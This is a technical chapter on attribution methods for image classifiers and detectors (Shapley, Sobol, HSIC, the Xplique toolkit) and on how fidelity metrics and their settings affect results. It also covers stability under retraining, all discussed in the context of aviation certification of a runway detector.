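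Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The program adds the regions to a blank image one by one and notes how much each raises the output, then averages over every possible order. The left line adds nothing if it arrives before the right one and 1 if it arrives after, so it scores 0.5, and the full result is (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The general formula for *d* regions is

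*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)!/*d*! × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

summed over every set *S* of regions that leaves out *i*. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove that among methods whose scores add up, only this one meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the output, absent inputs must get nothing, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. They also found a choice of *π* that makes LIME's regression return Shapley values. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, works from a sample of subsets. An exact calculation for a 7 × 7 grid would require 2⁴⁹ runs, or about 560 trillion.

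Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same result for the small function but can differ for others. For min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to *x*₁, while the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

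### Splitting the variance with Sobol indices

Two perturbation methods come from the Toulouse group. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance!*, took the first from sensitivity analysis, which engineers and economists use to find the inputs that most affect a complicated simulation. Their masks dim each region by a random amount between 0 and 1 instead of switching it on or off. The output then varies from mask to mask, and the method divides up its variance:

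Var(*f*) = Σ *V*ᵢ + Σ *V*ᵢⱼ + … + *V*₁…d

*V*ᵢ is the part due to region *i* alone, *V*ᵢⱼ is the extra part due to regions *i* and *j* together, and so on. Dividing each part by the total gives the Sobol indices, which sum to 1. A region's total index is the sum of all the indices that include that region, and Fel and colleagues use it as the region's score.

For the small function, with dimming spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 55/144. The tarmac accounts for 48 of the 55 parts, each line for 3, and the two lines in combination for 1. The total Sobol indices are therefore 48/55, 4/55, 4/55 and 0, or about (0.87, 0.07, 0.07, 0). The tarmac's index is twelve times a line's, but its Shapley value is only four times a line's, because variance depends on the square of an effect. This squaring alone makes strong regions stand out more in Sobol heatmaps.

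To estimate the total indices, a program draws two sets of *N* masks, *A* and *B*. For region *i* it makes a third set, *C*, which is identical to *A* except that region *i* takes its values from *B*. Any difference between the outputs for a mask in *A* and its partner in *C* must be due to region *i*, so

total indexᵢ ≈ Σⱼ (*f*(*A*ⱼ) − *f*(*C*ⱼ))² / (2*N* × variance)

The procedure takes *N*(*d* + 2) runs of the network. Fel and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid and *N* = 32, which makes 3,936 runs, about half as many as RISE needs for ResNet50. They took the masks from a sequence that covers the possible masks more evenly than random draws do.

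They also checked how quickly each method's heatmap stabilizes by comparing heatmaps from fewer runs with the same method's heatmap after 10,000 runs. After 7,000 runs, the rank correlation (1 if the regions are in the same order) was 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE, averaged over 500 images. A second engineer who repeated a RISE analysis with fresh masks could therefore get a noticeably different ranking, which matters if an independent reviewer has to reproduce the analysis.

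A Sobol index has no sign, so a region that lowers the runway score can be as bright as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes the sign from occlusion and recommend it for images that contain several kinds of object.

### Measuring dependence with HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) is a statistical measure of whether two quantities are related. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, apply it to each region's mask and the network's output. They draw *p* masks that show or hide each region at random, run the network on all of them and compute

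HSICᵢ = trace(*KHLH*) / (*p* − 1)²

*K* is a table showing whether each pair of masks treats region *i* the same way. *L* shows how close the outputs are for each pair, *H* subtracts the averages, and the trace is the sum along the diagonal. The score is high when masks that treat the region the same way tend to produce similar outputs.

For a region that is either visible or hidden, this means comparing the distribution of outputs in the two cases. In the small function, the output is 2 or 3 when the tarmac is visible and 0 or 1 when it is hidden. When the left line is visible, the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and when it is hidden only 0 and 2 occur. Hiding the sky does not change the distribution, so its score is zero. The other scores depend on how *L* measures closeness. HSIC can detect a region whose removal makes the outputs more erratic without shifting their mean, whereas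 RISE could miss it because it uses only the average output.

HSIC needs fewer runs than Sobol because it uses the same *p* runs for every region, while Sobol needs *p*(*d* + 2) runs for *d* regions to reach an error of the same order. Novello and colleagues used 764 or 1,536 runs with a 7 × 7 grid.

Novello and colleagues also designed *K* so that the scores separate into individual and joint effects. The joint effect of two regions is the HSIC of the pair minus the two individual scores. In a photograph of a puma, the two sides of its whiskers had a joint score of 9.2, while the highest score for a single region, around the eye and forehead, was 8.2. They chose their examples for clarity and say that not every image has significant interactions. For the runway's painted lines, a joint score would describe the model's computation more accurately than any division of credit between them.

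### Access, cost and the reasons for disagreement

Novello and colleagues measured the times in this table for ResNet50 on one graphics card. The numbers of runs are typical settings from the papers that introduced or compared the methods, so they may not exactly match the settings used for the timings.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Runs per heatmap | Seconds | Scores for the small function |
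|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (saliency) | Gradients | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.36 | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20 to 300 | 1.02 | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps | 1 forward, part of 1 backward | 0.13 (Grad-CAM++, a variant) | None |
| Occlusion | Outputs | 1 per region, plus 1 | Not timed | 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| RISE | Outputs | 4,000 to 8,000 | 8.43 | 2.25, 1.5, 1.5, 1.25 |
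| LIME | Outputs | 1,000 | 6.48 | 2, 0.5 to 1, 0.5 to 1, 0 |
| Shapley values | Outputs | 2ᵈ, or a sample | 4.10 (Kernel SHAP) | 2, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Sobol | Outputs | 3,936 | 5.25 | 0.87, 0.07, 0.07, 0 |
| HSIC | Outputs | 764 or 1,536 | 0.96 or 1.67 | Zero for the sky, others depend on settings |

Only the large ratios between these measured times are informative. SmoothGrad, which averages many gradients, took 0.06 seconds, while the single gradient took 0.36 seconds, so something other than the method must have affected the times.

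The scores differ because each method measures something different. The gradient shows which slight change to the input would move the output most, and occlusion shows how much the output would lose without a region. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide the output's difference from a baseline among the input features. A Sobol index measures how much a region contributes to the variation in output caused by random dimming. An applicant who wants to show that a detector doesn't need approach lights should probably start with occlusion, because it tests the effect of losing them more directly than methods that divide up credit. The applicant should then hide the lights along with anything the detector might use in their place.

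The second column also matters for certification because EASA's goals for explanations extend to the converted network on the aircraft, where specialised hardware may return outputs but no gradients. Engineers could still apply RISE, Sobol or HSIC directly to the converted network, but they would have to compute a Grad-CAM heatmap on the workstation version.

### The Xplique toolkit

Xplique is a free Python library that provides most of these methods through one interface. Thomas Fel began it as a side project during his doctorate in Toulouse under Thomas Serre, and Lucas Hervier and Antonin Poché of the DEEL team helped extend it. DEEL was already planning a similar library, with tutorials on its partners' industrial problems, according to its slides (DEEL, 2021). The slides date the start of its explainability work to October 2019 and list certification among the reasons for wanting explanations.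 DEEL also warns there about plausible but unfaithful explanations, which is a reason to supply metrics along with the methods.

Fel, Hervier and colleagues (2022), in *Xplique*, presented the toolkit at a computer vision workshop. The paper's authors came from ANITI, IRT Saint Exupéry, Brown University, SNCF and the engineering firm Scalian. The library now has five parts:

- attribution methods, including all those in the table above;
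- metrics that score the resulting heatmaps for fidelity, stability and consistency;
- concept methods, including the group's own CRAFT, which extracts concepts automatically;
- feature visualisation, which creates images that strongly activate a chosen part of the network;
- example-based methods, which explain an output by retrieving similar or contrasting cases from a dataset.

### From model to heatmap to score

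Every attribution method explains a single number, which the user has to choose first. A classifier returns a score for each class, and the user selects which score to explain by supplying a label with each image. The "runway" and "taxiway" scores for the same image can have quite different heatmaps. For regression, the number might be the aircraft's predicted distance from the centreline.

Object detectors are harder to explain because each detection consists of a box, a confidence that the box contains an object, and a probability for each class. Novello and colleagues follow an earlier method, D-RISE, that combines these into one score. The score is higher when the box found in the masked image overlaps more with the original box, has similar class probabilities, and has high confidence. A region may then be bright because hiding it moved the box or changed the label, and the heatmap alone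 doesn't show which. An applicant with a requirement on the runway's position might do better to explain the position by itself.

Once the output is chosen, a run takes three steps. The user first gives the trained model to an explainer, such as Grad-CAM, and passes it the images and labels to get the heatmaps. They then give the same model, images and labels to a metric. Finally, they pass the heatmaps to the metric, which returns a score. Deletion, for instance, removes pixels in order of importance and records how fast the output falls. Switching explainers means changing one name in the code. This makes it easy to compare methods, but also to try a dozen and submit the most convincing heatmap, so a certifier would want to know that the applicant chose the method in advance.

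Explaining a detection takes much longer than explaining a classification. On the detector YOLOv4, Novello and colleagues needed 34 seconds per image with HSIC, 155 with D-RISE and 192 with Kernel SHAP. At those speeds, one graphics card would need about a week with HSIC, or about a month with D-RISE, to compute heatmaps for the 17,000 synthetic images in the LARD runway collection. In one image, the detector had labelled a zebra as a cat. The HSIC heatmap highlighted a real cat in the corner, but the D-RISE heatmap did not. The real cat plausibly explains the mistake, but the researchers had no independent record of the cause to check this against.

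### Present state and related libraries

Xplique's developers wrote it for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. The new features that Hervier and Poché list in their April 2024 slides include a wrapper for models written in PyTorch, the main alternative to TensorFlow, and support for object detection and segmentation, which labels every pixel. According to the PyPI download page, *Xplique*, release 1.1.0 already had the same attribution methods and metrics but lacked CRAFT and the example-based methods.

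Xplique's PyTorch support is still partial. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Xplique*, an undated copy of the project's own description, Grad-CAM and feature visualisation work only with TensorFlow, and Grad-CAM only for classification. The four methods that accept any function that returns outputs are occlusion, RISE, LIME and Kernel SHAP. The description lists Sobol and HSIC only for TensorFlow and PyTorch, although neither method needs gradients in principle. To explain a converted network on aircraft hardware, an engineer would therefore have to use one of those four slower or cruder methods, or adapt the code.

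According to the same description, some methods may not work properly with Keras 3, the version of TensorFlow's model-building interface that became standard with TensorFlow 2.16. The developers recommend TensorFlow 2.15 or earlier while they work on a fix. This is a bigger problem for an applicant than for researchers, because the applicant would have to show that the heatmap software handles the project's model correctly. The MIT licence lets anyone inspect and change the code but provides no warranty, so the applicant would have to carry out any tool qualification.

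Fel and colleagues described Xplique as the first library of its kind based on TensorFlow and named Captum as the PyTorch precedent. Xplique's developers also recommend tf-explain on their own page, and it too offers several attribution methods for TensorFlow, so the claim needs some qualification. Xplique stands out for combining heatmaps with concept-based methods, feature visualisation and a set of metrics. Captum is the more natural choice for a team that works in PyTorch and mainly wants attributions. Quantus specialises in evaluation, with more than thirty metrics, and can score heatmaps made with other tools, so an applicant could use it to cross-check Xplique's results.

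The group has moved towards PyTorch and concept-based explanation in its newer libraries. Besides Interpreto, these include Overcomplete, a PyTorch library that Fel developed to extract concepts from large vision models.

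## Fidelity metrics and how their settings change the result

An engineer who has run ten attribution methods on the same runway image has no correct heatmap to compare the results against, so can't look up which one best reflects what the network computed. Printing every multiplication and addition behind the score of 0.96 would give a complete record of the computation, but it would run to millions of lines and still not rank the regions by importance.

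Human judgement can't solve this problem. In the Pointing Game, a common test, a heatmap passes if its brightest pixel falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. If a runway detector relies on approach lights, a faithful heatmap fails because its brightest pixel is in front of the runway, outside the box. Fel and colleagues, who used the Pointing Game to test their Sobol method, point out that it also doesn't work when the network's answer is wrong, and explaining errors is one of the main uses of a heatmap.

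*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that for some models and inputs, different kinds of explanation can each be correct. Take the function 2*x*₁ + *x*₂*x*₃, where *x*₁ is the tarmac and *x*₂ and *x*₃ are the painted lines. The Shapley values are 2 for the tarmac and 0.5 for each painted line. Another kind of explanation lists the fewest regions that keep the output at or above some threshold. For a threshold of 2, it lists only the tarmac. Both explanations are correct, although only the first includes the painted lines.

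Researchers therefore measure fidelity indirectly. They alter the parts of the image that a heatmap marks as important and check whether the output changes accordingly. Xplique's main metrics of this kind are Deletion, Insertion and MuFidelity. (The toolkit also has some cheaper variants, measures of how concentrated a heatmap is, and MeGe, which concerns stability under retraining.)

### Deletion and Insertion

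Petsiuk and colleagues introduced Deletion and Insertion together with RISE. Deletion works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap scores, highest first.
2. Replace the top-ranked batch with the baseline and run the network on the altered image.
3. Replace the next batch as well, and continue until only the baseline is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of the image replaced, and measure the area under the curve.

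If *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after *k* of *K* steps, the area is

Deletion = (1/*K*) Σₖ [ *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) + *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) ] / 2

A low area is good, because it means the output fell sharply as soon as the supposedly important pixels were deleted. For the small function with a baseline of 0, deleting *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and *x*₄ in that order gives outputs of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The area is 0.625, or 0.21 as a fraction of the original output. The reverse order gives outputs of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the fraction rises to 0.71.

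Insertion starts from an all-baseline image and restores the pixels, most important first. The formula is the same, but a high area is now good. For the small function, the outputs are 0, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the area is 0.71. Reversed deletion removes the least important pixels first, so it produces the same images in the opposite order and its outputs are these numbers read backwards. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use this equivalence to show that the Insertion and reversed deletion curves carry the same information if they share a baseline. Xplique's Deletion removes the most important pixels first, so it produces different images and can disagree with Insertion. Researchers also usually use a black baseline for Deletion and a blurred copy of the image for Insertion.

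Both metrics use only the ranking of the pixels. On the small function, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE, LIME, Shapley values and Sobol indices all rank the tarmac first, the lines second and the sky last, so they all score 0.21, even though RISE gives the sky a value of 1.25. VarGrad gives the lines a positive value and both the tarmac and the sky zero, so its score depends on how the program breaks the tie. It scores 0.46 if the tarmac comes before the sky and 0.63 if the sky comes first.

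The documentation for DEEL's *Deletion* metric warns that the number of steps and the share of the image replaced "may drastically change the score". By default, Xplique replaces the whole image in ten steps, so each step replaces about 5,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. A distant runway that covers 60 × 60 pixels could disappear in the first step, and the score would then not depend on how the heatmap ranked the parts of the runway. Even in the small function, replacing two regions per step instead of one raises the score from 0.21 to 0.25.

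The default baseline is 0, which is black for a network that takes pixel values between 0 and 1 but mid-grey for one that takes values between −1 and 1. Two engineers who both accept the default may therefore be running different tests.

They also have to decide which output to track. Many networks compute a raw score, called a logit, and then convert it to a probability. Hiding part of the tarmac cuts the detector's probability by about half, from 0.96 to 0.51, but removes almost all of the logit, which falls from about 3.2 to about 0.04. DEEL's *API*, the reference page for the metrics, states that there is no consensus on which to use and that the choice affects which methods rank best. By default, Xplique uses whichever output the model returns.

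### MuFidelity

MuFidelity tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed that when several features are set to a baseline, the output should change in proportion to the sum of their scores. A program draws random subsets *S* of a fixed size *k*, sets each subset to the baseline, and correlates the predicted changes with the actual ones:

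*μF* = Corr( Σ *g*ᵢ over *i* in *S*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* at the baseline) )

where *g*ᵢ is the heatmap's score for feature *i*. According to DEEL's *MuFidelity*, Xplique's default is to divide the image into a 9 × 9 grid, black out 20% of it at a time, and repeat this for 200 subsets. There are more than 10 quadrillion ways to choose 16 cells out of 81. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate.

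Changing only the subset size can change which method scores higher. With a baseline of 0, hiding one region of the small function lowers the output by 2, 1, 1 or 0, depending on the region. These drops equal the gradient's scores, so the gradient gets a correlation of 1.00, while Integrated Gradients, with scores of (2, 0.5, 0.5, 0), gets 0.94. When regions are hidden in pairs, hiding both lines lowers the output by only 1. The gradient's scores for the two lines add up to 2, while those of Integrated Gradients add up to 1, matching the drop. Over all six pairs, Integrated Gradients has the higher correlation, 0.96 compared with 0.91 for the gradient.

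| Regions hidden at a time | Type of correlation | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Pearson (uses the values) | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Two | Pearson | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| One | Spearman (uses the ranks) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two | Spearman | 0.90 | 0.95 |

DEEL's formula has only "Corr", without naming the type of correlation, and for single regions this determines whether the gradient wins or ties.

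A baseline of 1 makes all these metrics useless for the small function, because every input already equals 1 and "removing" a region changes nothing. Every removal order scores 1 on Deletion, and MuFidelity has no changes to correlate. The same problem affects any part of a real image that resembles the baseline, such as the dark sky on a night approach when the baseline is black.

Some researchers instead test whether the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, a property called completeness. But Integrated Gradients has this property by design, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such methods "pass trivially".

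### Early evidence that the metrics disagree

The conflicts in the small function also occur in real networks. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored heatmaps for all 10,000 test images. They compared four attribution methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the network, so no sensible fidelity metric should rate it highly.

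The edge detector did badly when the researchers removed the most important pixels first. When they removed the least important first, the order of the methods reversed, and the edge detector was one of the two best. Edge maps give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing a flat area with the average colour destroys little information, so the output changed little for reasons unrelated to what the network used.

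Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. A method's average score is therefore weak evidence about any single heatmap, such as one from an accident investigation.

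Different metrics also agreed poorly with each other. The team compared a metric that removes the most important pixels with a correlation metric that hides one pixel at a time, much like MuFidelity with subsets of one pixel. Across images, the correlation between the two metrics' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the attribution method. The experiment used one small network with 86% accuracy, and the researchers present it only as proof that such metrics can be unreliable.

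### The baseline problem

The Toulouse group has since studied the baseline on larger networks in *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025). They used Xplique to score more than 20,000 heatmaps and tried 11 baselines, including black, the mean and median colours, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions that kept part of the image's fine or coarse pattern. On ResNet50, the Deletion ranking of more than 15 attribution methods changed greatly with the baseline. Deletion was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

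They also show that the problem arises even in a weighted sum of the inputs. For *f* = 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ at the point (0.2, 0.9), setting *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 0.6 and setting *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 0.9, so the best deletion order starts with *x*₂. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients all give this order. If "removing" an input instead means shifting it down by a random amount, the current values no longer matter, and shifting *x*₁ has three times the effect because its weight is three times as large. The best order then starts with *x*₁, as in the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. (The published proof adds positive noise, which would raise the output here, so the noise has to be negative for the result to hold as stated.) Each group of methods is optimal for one baseline, and nothing in the model makes either baseline preferable.

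On ResNet50, Insertion gave a much more stable ranking than Deletion, but for a bad reason, since on average 80% of its score came from images far outside the training data. Picard and colleagues measured this as the distance between each altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of baseline values, so a heatmap scores well if its first few pixels quickly bring the image close to the training data. Deletion starts from the real image and accumulates most of its score before the image moves far from the training data.

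An ideal baseline would remove information while keeping the image similar to the training data. None of the standard baselines did both, and those that removed more information made the image look less like the training data. Black and grey were also not neutral inputs, because the network still confidently predicted a class in most cases when a baseline filled the whole image.

A generative model could fill each gap realistically, but the filled-in content can preserve the important information. Picard and colleagues use the well-known "Huskies vs. Wolves" example, in which a classifier tells the two animals apart by whether there is snow in the background. If the metric deletes the snow, the generative model paints in more snow. If a runway detector relies on approach lights, a generative model that had seen many airports might well paint the lights back in.

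One proposed solution is to compute a baseline for each network. An optimisation program adjusts an image until the output of the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so that the last layer receives almost no information. This baseline gave a better compromise than the standard ones. However, the program may not find the best image, and the result differs greatly between networks. An applicant who retrained the detector would need a new baseline, so the scores from before and after retraining would not come from the same test.

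Combining metrics hasn't solved the problem either. In 2024, Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the Deletion score from the Insertion score, and found that the resulting ranking was more stable. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 baselines, including some that remove more information, and found that the ranking still depended on the baseline. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also reports this difference, and averages every metric over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines. Averaging prevents a researcher from choosing the baseline that gives the best result, but it also hides any differences between the baselines' results, which a certifier would want to see.

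### Retraining the network on damaged images

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2019, called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). An engineer computes heatmaps for all the training images, replaces the pixels that each heatmap ranks as most important, and trains a new network on the damaged images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. If the new network's accuracy is much lower than the original's, the replaced pixels must have carried useful information.

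ROAR scores a method as a whole and can't score a single heatmap. It also requires retraining the network for every method and every fraction of pixels removed. Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their tests for both reasons. A more basic problem for certification is that ROAR tests a retrained network instead of the one on the aircraft. If the original detector used the approach lights and the retrained one learns to work without them, accuracy may hardly fall, and heatmaps that correctly highlighted the lights would score poorly.

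The shape of the replaced region can also leak the class label. If a heatmap method always highlights the runway, the pixels replaced with the baseline value form a pale, tapering patch, and the new network can learn to associate that patch with the label "runway". In *F-Fidelity* (2025), Zheng, Shirani and colleagues cite this leak, which Rong and colleagues identified in 2022, as the main reason to replace ROAR.

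In F-Fidelity, engineers fine-tune a copy of the network once, on images with random parts missing. The missing parts don't depend on any heatmap, so their shape carries no information. The metric then removes a random selection of the pixels that a heatmap marks as important, up to the maximum share of the image removed during fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning removed up to 10% of each image and a heatmap marks 40% of the image as important, the metric removes at most a quarter of the marked area at a time.

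This avoids the leak and requires much less training, but the score is still for a fine-tuned copy of the network. An applicant would have to show that fine-tuning had not changed which features the network relies on, and would need a trustworthy measure of fidelity to show it.

### Testing the metrics against known answers

Evaluators could test a fidelity metric on cases where the correct result is known. One approach is to use a model that people can read, such as a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a short series of yes-or-no tests. The list of those tests is the correct explanation, so a good metric should give it a top score. However, success with a tree is limited evidence that the metric works on a deep network. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create known answers by generating images according to rules, but they could do so only for very simple models, and the results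 did not match what they found with more complex ones.

Zheng and colleagues tested fidelity metrics on realistic networks by checking whether each metric ranked heatmaps in the expected order. They added increasing amounts of random noise to heatmaps from an established attribution method. Each noisier version should be less faithful than the one before, so a good metric should rank it lower. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered this order consistently better than earlier metrics. The standard removal metric sometimes gave completely random heatmaps a better score than heatmaps that matched the known explanation.

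This is the best evidence so far that one fidelity metric is better than another, but the test assumes that the original heatmaps were faithful, since adding noise to a wrong heatmap doesn't necessarily make it worse. The test also shows only that a metric can detect heavy damage. An applicant choosing between two reasonable methods needs a metric that can detect much smaller differences.

### How the Toulouse methods score

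The Toulouse group has tested its own methods mainly with Deletion and Insertion. The table shows results from Novello and colleagues, who compared HSIC with ten other methods on ResNet50, using 1,000 photographs from the standard ImageNet dataset. The ranks are out of 11, and HSIC's are for its more accurate setting.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Rank | Insertion (higher is better) | Rank |
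|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.105 | 1 | 0.481 | 4 |
| RISE | 0.114 | 2 | 0.554 | 1 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 3 | 0.370 | 9 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.124 | 4 | 0.497 | 3 |
| VarGrad | 0.134 | 6 | 0.527 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 7 | 0.386 | 7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.185 | 10 | 0.480 | 5 |
| LIME | 0.186 | 11 | 0.472 | 6 |

HSIC has the best Deletion score, and Sobol drops from third to ninth on Insertion. Novello and colleagues suggest that sharp heatmaps score better on Deletion because they pick out a small decisive region, while diffuse ones like RISE's score better on Insertion because they add useful secondary detail early. If so, the metrics partly measure how spread out a heatmap is, which is as much a matter of style as of fidelity.

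Fel and colleagues emphasised Deletion when they introduced the Sobol method, arguing that the first few inserted pixels contribute too much to the Insertion score. Later measurements by Picard and colleagues support this argument. But Sobol also does much better on Deletion, so a certifier would want a reason for preferring that metric that predates the results.

The ranking also changes between networks and between papers. VarGrad is second on Insertion for ResNet50 but tenth for the older VGG16. HSIC has the best Deletion score on ResNet50 and VGG16, but Integrated Gradients scores better on EfficientNet and SmoothGrad scores better on MobileNetV2. Fel and colleagues reported Deletion scores of 0.121 for Sobol and 0.127 for RISE on a slightly different version of ResNet50, the reverse of their order in the table. In the same test, occlusion scored 0.350, much worse than the 0.235 they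 got by deleting pixels at random. This is surprising because occlusion itself works by hiding regions, and an applicant would have to explain such a result before relying on either the method or the metric.

The same conflict appears in object detection, which is closer to what a runway system does. On YOLOv4, HSIC did better than Kernel SHAP and D-RISE on Insertion and MuFidelity but worse than both on Deletion. Its MuFidelity score was 0.568, against 0.476 for Kernel SHAP and 0.442 for D-RISE. Novello and colleagues also found that their MuFidelity estimates for image classifiers typically varied by about 20%, so small differences on that metric mean little.

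Since 2025, researchers have also begun to train attribution methods directly on the metrics. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce heatmaps that optimise the insertion and deletion curves. Their method beat the alternatives on average and did well on some metrics it was not trained for. If the curves measure the right thing, this is a legitimate way to get a good ranking of pixels. But a high insertion score from a method trained to maximise insertion is not independent evidence of fidelity, just as a model's score on its own training data is not evidence of how it will perform in service.

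### What an applicant would have to fix in advance

Even an applicant who chose the attribution method in advance could pick a flattering metric. Combining 11 baselines, two output scales, several step sizes and three metrics gives dozens of ways to score the same heatmap. Hervier and Poché list support for multiple baselines among Xplique's features, which helps in checking how sensitive a score is to the baseline. A certifier could give weight to a score only if the applicant had written down the settings before scoring and had reasons for them.

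*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) offers a way to find those reasons. It calls two metrics "rank-non-equivalent" if they put the same two explanations in opposite orders in at least one case. MuFidelity with single regions and MuFidelity with pairs meet this definition, as the small function shows. The paper proves the same for three widely used criteria: how well the scores predict changes in the output, how far the output falls without the highlighted features, and how far it falls when only those features remain.

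They argue that such conflicts are not measurement errors. The requirement that an explanation reflect the model leaves three things open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation has to determine all three. Their test case is the letter in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. They examined one bank's procedure for choosing those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

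An aviation requirement can settle more than a general wish for transparency. Suppose the detector must find runways whose approach lights are off, and the applicant offers heatmaps to show that it doesn't depend on the lights. The relevant comparison is between images with and without lights, not between images with and without black squares. If the images are synthetic, engineers may be able to render the same scene again with the lights off, which avoids both the choice of baseline and most of the problem of unfamiliar images. The average over all images is the wrong way to combine the results, because the requirement covers every approach in the ODD and an average can hide a few bad failures. (The same pairs of images also test the requirement directly, without any heatmap.)

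Published protocols show how much detail is possible. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) specifies settings that differ from Xplique's defaults at almost every point:

| Setting | Xplique's defaults | *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | Mean colour of the training images |
| Steps for Deletion and Insertion | 10 | 100 |
| Output | Whatever the model returns | Probability |
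| Subsets for the correlation metric | 200, each covering 20% of the image | 100, each covering about 5% of the input values |
| Unit that the correlation metric hides | Cell of a 9 × 9 grid | Single colour value of a pixel |

It also fixes the order in which the program removes pixels with equal scores. A score of 0.5 under one of these protocols has no clear relation to 0.5 under the other. Quantus' *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* similarly warns that its version of the correlation metric is likely to be sensitive to the baseline, the subset size and the number of subsets.

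A defensible protocol for the runway detector would record at least the following before anyone computed a heatmap:

- the requirement that the heatmaps support, and what result would count against them;
- the exact network, preferably the converted one on the aircraft, and whether the metric tracks its logits or its probabilities;
- the attribution method and all its settings, including the random seed;
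- the baseline, with the network's output on an image that is all baseline, and a second baseline as a check;
- the number of steps, the size and number of subsets, the type of correlation, and the treatment of ties and negative scores;
- the images, drawn from across the ODD, with results for each image as well as the average;
- what the applicant will conclude if the metrics disagree.

The protocol also needs controls. Quantus' *User guidelines* recommend scoring a random explanation to check that a metric works in a given setting, and add that a single metric is never sufficient. An edge detector is a harder control than a random heatmap because its output looks like an explanation. Deliberately damaged heatmaps, like those of Zheng and colleagues, would show how large an error the metric can detect on this network. The guidelines also warn that the metrics' inventors have not verified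 Quantus' versions. If an applicant uses Quantus to cross-check Xplique, the two programs should first give the same score on a function simple enough to work out by hand.

Preparing a fidelity test carefully does not establish what score should count as a pass. The Deletion scores of the best four methods in Novello and colleagues' table lie between 0.105 and 0.124, and nothing in the literature connects a value in that range to a level of risk. A relative criterion would be easier to defend. For example, the heatmap could be required to beat both the random heatmap and the edge detector on a stated share of the images, under both baselines. The applicant would still have to persuade the certifier that this share was high enough.

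## Stability of explanations when the model is retrained

A heatmap can pass every fidelity test even if the network it describes should not be certified. Even a network with random weights reacts to something in the image, and a good attribution method will identify it. *How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats fidelity as only a first step towards trust.

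In one test, researchers deliberately damaged networks by adding random noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of the layers, or by training on data with the same shares of wrong labels. The MuFidelity scores, averaged over 10,000 images, hardly changed. This isn't a defect in the metric, but a certifier also needs to know whether the network has learned anything general.

Fel and colleagues ask whether an explanation stays the same when the model is retrained. The idea comes from learning theory, where a training algorithm is stable if leaving out any one example changes its error on any input by at most a small constant. This is different from stability under small changes to the image. If a detector has learned from thousands of pictures that runways have long straight edges, retraining it without some of those pictures should not move the bright parts of the heatmap.

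### Cross-training and the two scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the data into *k* equal parts, called folds.
2. Train *k* models, each on all the data except one fold, and check that their accuracies are similar.
3. Take an image from fold *i*. Compute a heatmap with model *i*, which has never seen the image, and with each of the other models, which have.
4. Measure the distance between model *i*'s heatmap and each of the others.
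5. Put the distance in a set *S*⁼ if both models classified the image correctly, and in a set *S*≠ if only one did. Discard it if both were wrong.

One of the two models must not have been trained on the image, because two models that had both memorised it might produce the same heatmap for that reason alone. The distances compare heatmaps of the same image, since a runway appears in a different place in each photograph. Fel and colleagues used five folds, so any two models shared three quarters of their training images. Changing the other quarter is a much bigger change than leaving out one example.

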